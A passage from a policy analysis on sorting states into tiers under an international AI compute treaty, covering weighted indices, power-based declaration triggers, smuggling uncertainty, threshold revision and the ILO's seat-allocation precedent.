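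With equal weights of 0.2, the United States scores about 1.8. China's five logarithms are 1.68 for chips, 1.30 for speed, 1.04 for power, 0.09 for cluster size and 0.56 for training, which average 0.93 and put it just below the top tier. If speed gets a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.15 each, China scores 1.03 and enters the top tier. If cluster size gets the 0.4 instead, China scores only 0.72. Any government could calculate these scores before the negotiations and argue for the weights that suit it.

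A score this close to a threshold is also easy to change. About 1.2 million of China's chips come from its smaller designers, but they provide only about 200,000 H100e. Scrapping them would reduce China's compute by a tenth and, with the extra weight on speed, lower its score from 1.03 to 0.99, which would move it out of the top tier.

The formula cannot handle a missing or zero value. Malaysia's hardware gives it positive scores on four metrics, but the size of its largest training run is unknown. With equal weights and the upper estimates for Nusajaya, Malaysia would be in the middle tier if that run used more than about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP and in the light tier if it used less. Drafters could set a minimum value for each metric, but that minimum would then determine Malaysia's tier.

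The International Labour Organization (ILO) faced a similar dispute from its founding in 1919. Its constitution reserved eight of the twelve government seats on its Governing Body for the members "of chief industrial importance", but did not define how to measure this. The committee that organised the first conference used several indicators, some absolute, such as the size of the industrial workforce, and others relative to population or area. The relative indicators favoured small industrial countries such as Switzerland, and the list omitted India.

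India protested, pointing to its large industrial workforce and long railways. The Council of the League of Nations made the final decision in 1922 and included both India and Canada among the eight. The dispute was less about the facts of Indian industry than about whether to judge a country by its total or in proportion to its size. China and the United States could have a similar argument over total computing speed and cluster size, even if they agreed on every number.

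Drafters of a tiered treaty could adopt two of the ILO's later rules. First, an impartial committee must now consider which states qualify before the Governing Body decides. Second, a state may appeal to the organisation's annual conference, but the decision applies in the meantime. Without the second rule, a state could postpone inspections for years by disputing its tier.

An index can also be hard to change once some states benefit from it. Ten states now hold the reserved seats. An amendment adopted in 1986 to abolish these seats needed ratification by two-thirds of the members, including at least five of those ten. A compute treaty could avoid this problem by giving no single tier of states a veto over new weights.

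### A visible trigger followed by a count

Applying the metrics in sequence uses each where it works best. Outsiders first estimate power, which they can see, and this estimate determines only whether a state must declare its chips. Inspectors then count the chips at the declared sites, and the state's total computing speed determines its tier.

The trigger has to be well below the tier's threshold to allow for efficient chips and errors in the estimate. At Colossus 2's ratio of 1,184 H100e per megawatt, a state could have 100,000 H100e with about 84 MW. Since Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, the agency might estimate only 60 MW. A trigger of 60 MW would catch about nine in ten states at the threshold, if estimates are too high as often as too low and the agency has found all the sites.

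The United States, China and Malaysia are far above 60 MW, and the Emirates would be too once Stargate UAE opened. France's known Mistral site has 44 MW. But Microsoft's 25,000 GPUs would need about 55 MW at the Dalton site's 2.2 kilowatts per chip, which would bring France's total to roughly 99 MW and require it to make a declaration.

A country with only the Zhangbei site would also have to make a declaration because of the site's 169 MW. Inspectors would find 213,211 H20s, convert them to 32,000 H100e and place the country in the light tier. The country would go through one declaration and one inspection to avoid the regular burden of the middle tier.

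The main weakness is that a state can stay below the trigger by keeping its sites small. Ten sites of 9 MW each could hold more than 100,000 H100e, and outsiders might miss all of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes checking that known data centers are accounted for from checking that no state has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. The agency has to do both, and counting declared chips does only the first. The agency could add a second trigger based on chip deliveries, or require a declaration when whistleblowers or intelligence agencies report hidden sites.

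Cluster size could serve as the trigger instead. It would catch a state with one large site sooner, but miss a state with many medium-sized ones. Using either power or cluster size as the trigger would add little cost, because the agency would estimate both from the same images.

The power trigger would also need regular revision. Pilz and colleagues find that leading AI supercomputers deliver about 34% more computing speed per watt each year. The trigger would have to fall from 60 MW to about 45 MW after one year and 33 MW after two to cover the same computing speed.

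### Placing a state when the estimate is uncertain

China's total, for example, is very uncertain because of smuggling. Its legal purchases and domestic chips come to about 1.36 million H100e. Whether we add Epoch AI's lower, median or upper estimate of smuggled compute, the total is above the illustrative top-tier threshold of 1 million, so the uncertainty would not affect China's tier. It would if the top tier started at 2 million or 2.5 million.

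| Estimate used | China's total (H100e) | Top tier from 2 million | Top tier from 2.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 1.65 million | middle | middle |
| Median | 2.02 million | top | middle |
| Upper bound | 2.96 million | top | top |

Placing China by the lower bound gives it no reason to disclose anything. If its true total is 2.5 million, accurate records would only raise its tier. The rule also rewards secrecy, because poorer evidence widens the range and reduces the lower bound.

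Placing states by their median estimate gives them a reason to disclose only in some cases. With a threshold of 2 million, China would be in the top tier, although the odds that it belonged there would be roughly even, and it could leave by proving that its total was lower. With a threshold of 2.5 million, it would already be in the middle tier and would do better not to disclose, although there would be perhaps a one-in-seven chance that it belonged in the top tier.

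Under the upper bound, China would be in the top tier with either threshold. If its true total were below the threshold, it would gain by letting inspectors confirm this. A refusal would give the agency some evidence that the total was higher, since a state that could easily prove it belonged in a lower tier would usually do so. But a state might also refuse for security reasons, and its government may not know how many smuggled chips its companies have. The upper bound also places some states too high until they produce evidence of a lower total.

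The uncertainty sometimes comes from old images rather than from anything the state has done. Epoch AI's latest high-resolution image of Nusajaya dates from March 2026, and its latest image of Stargate UAE is from November 2025. A newer image might show, without any help from the host state, whether the buildings are finished. Placing either country by its upper estimate would be unfair if that estimate was high because the agency had not looked recently. The agency should therefore have to obtain recent images before it asks a state to disprove the upper estimate.

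Disclosure can also reveal fairly little. To establish cluster size, Malaysia could ask the operator to show inspectors how the Nusajaya buildings connect, without revealing what the chips compute. But an unchecked declaration should not lower a state's tier, because under any of these rules a state near a threshold has a reason to understate its total.

### Fixed thresholds and shares of world compute

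A threshold of 1% of world compute was about 200,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Recent estimates of growth in world capacity include 2.6-fold and 3.3-fold a year, which would raise the threshold to about 520,000 or 660,000 H100e by the end of 2026. Nusajaya's 584,000 H100e lie between these figures, so an uncertain estimate of what other countries have built could decide Malaysia's tier. A fixed threshold of 100,000 H100e would not depend on that estimate.

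The difference grows with time. If Stargate UAE reaches 2.02 million H100e in January 2028, it will be larger than any site in the world today. At the faster growth rate, 1% of world compute would then be about 2.2 million H100e, and the Emirates could still be in the light tier. At the slower rate, 1% would be about 1.35 million H100e, and they would be in the middle tier. A threshold set as a share of world compute suits a treaty about who leads in AI, but not one about dangerous models.

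More states cross a fixed threshold over time, at a rate that depends on the metric. The table shows how long each metric's leading value takes to grow tenfold. The hardware rates come from Pilz and colleagues' data on the largest systems from 2019 to 2025, and the training rate is Epoch AI's estimate for frontier language models since 2020.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Years to grow tenfold |
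|---|---|---|
| Chips in the leading systems | 1.6-fold | 4.9 |
| Power of the leading systems | 2.0-fold | 3.3 |
| Computing speed of the leading systems | 2.5-fold | 2.5 |
| Largest training runs | 5-fold | 1.4 |

A threshold set in chips lasts longest, but mainly because a chip count ignores how much faster each new chip is. The record for computing speed at one site has also recently grown faster than these hardware rates, at 3.3-fold a year, or tenfold in under two years.

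### Scheduled revision and a margin between tiers

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that any compute threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. A treaty could require a technical body to recalculate the thresholds on a set date each year, using an agreed formula, and let the new values take effect unless a large majority of the parties objects. If the parties had to approve every change instead, states that expected to move up a tier could block it.

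If a treaty's tiers are meant to track which states lead in AI, the formula would raise the top threshold as those states build more compute. For a treaty concerned with a particular capability, it would lower the threshold as algorithms improve, because the same capability would then take less compute. With efficiency tripling each year, a threshold of 100,000 H100e would fall to about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two.

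That is close to the size at which outsiders can no longer reliably find a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point", and they expect searches for hidden sites to reach it before monitoring of known sites does. After about two years of such revisions, the agency could no longer rely on satellite images to trigger declarations from states near the threshold. By then, either the agency would need chip tracking in place or the parties would have to accept a higher threshold than the capability warrants.

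Annual revisions can also move a state back and forth between tiers when little has changed. In about half the reviews, random errors alone would change the tier of a state whose true value is exactly at the threshold. Each move would mean new inspection arrangements and probably a new dispute.

Setting the level for leaving a tier below the level for entering it reduces this problem. For instance, a state might enter the top tier at 1 million H100e but leave it only after two consecutive annual estimates below 700,000, which is the entry threshold divided by about 1.4. If the estimates are as accurate as Epoch AI's power estimates, a state that really has 1 million would be estimated at below 700,000 about one year in ten. If the errors were independent, this would happen twice in a row in about 1% of two-year periods.

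Repeated errors are less independent than that, because analysts may misidentify the same equipment every year. A correction can also exceed the margin. For example, Epoch AI's correction for Wuhu changed the figure by a factor of 1.8. An inspector's count should therefore be able to change a state's tier immediately, and the two-year wait should apply only to estimates made from outside.

The margin is designed to make it easier to enter a tier than to leave it, so it places some states too high to avoid placing others too low. It also treats states with equal compute differently. A state whose compute has fallen from 1.2 million to 800,000 H100e would remain in the top tier, while one that has grown from 500,000 to 800,000 would be in the middle tier. This is partly justified because the state that lost compute may still have developers who know how to train large models. If it has only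 lost a foreign tenant, it could ask for an inspection and leave the tier early.
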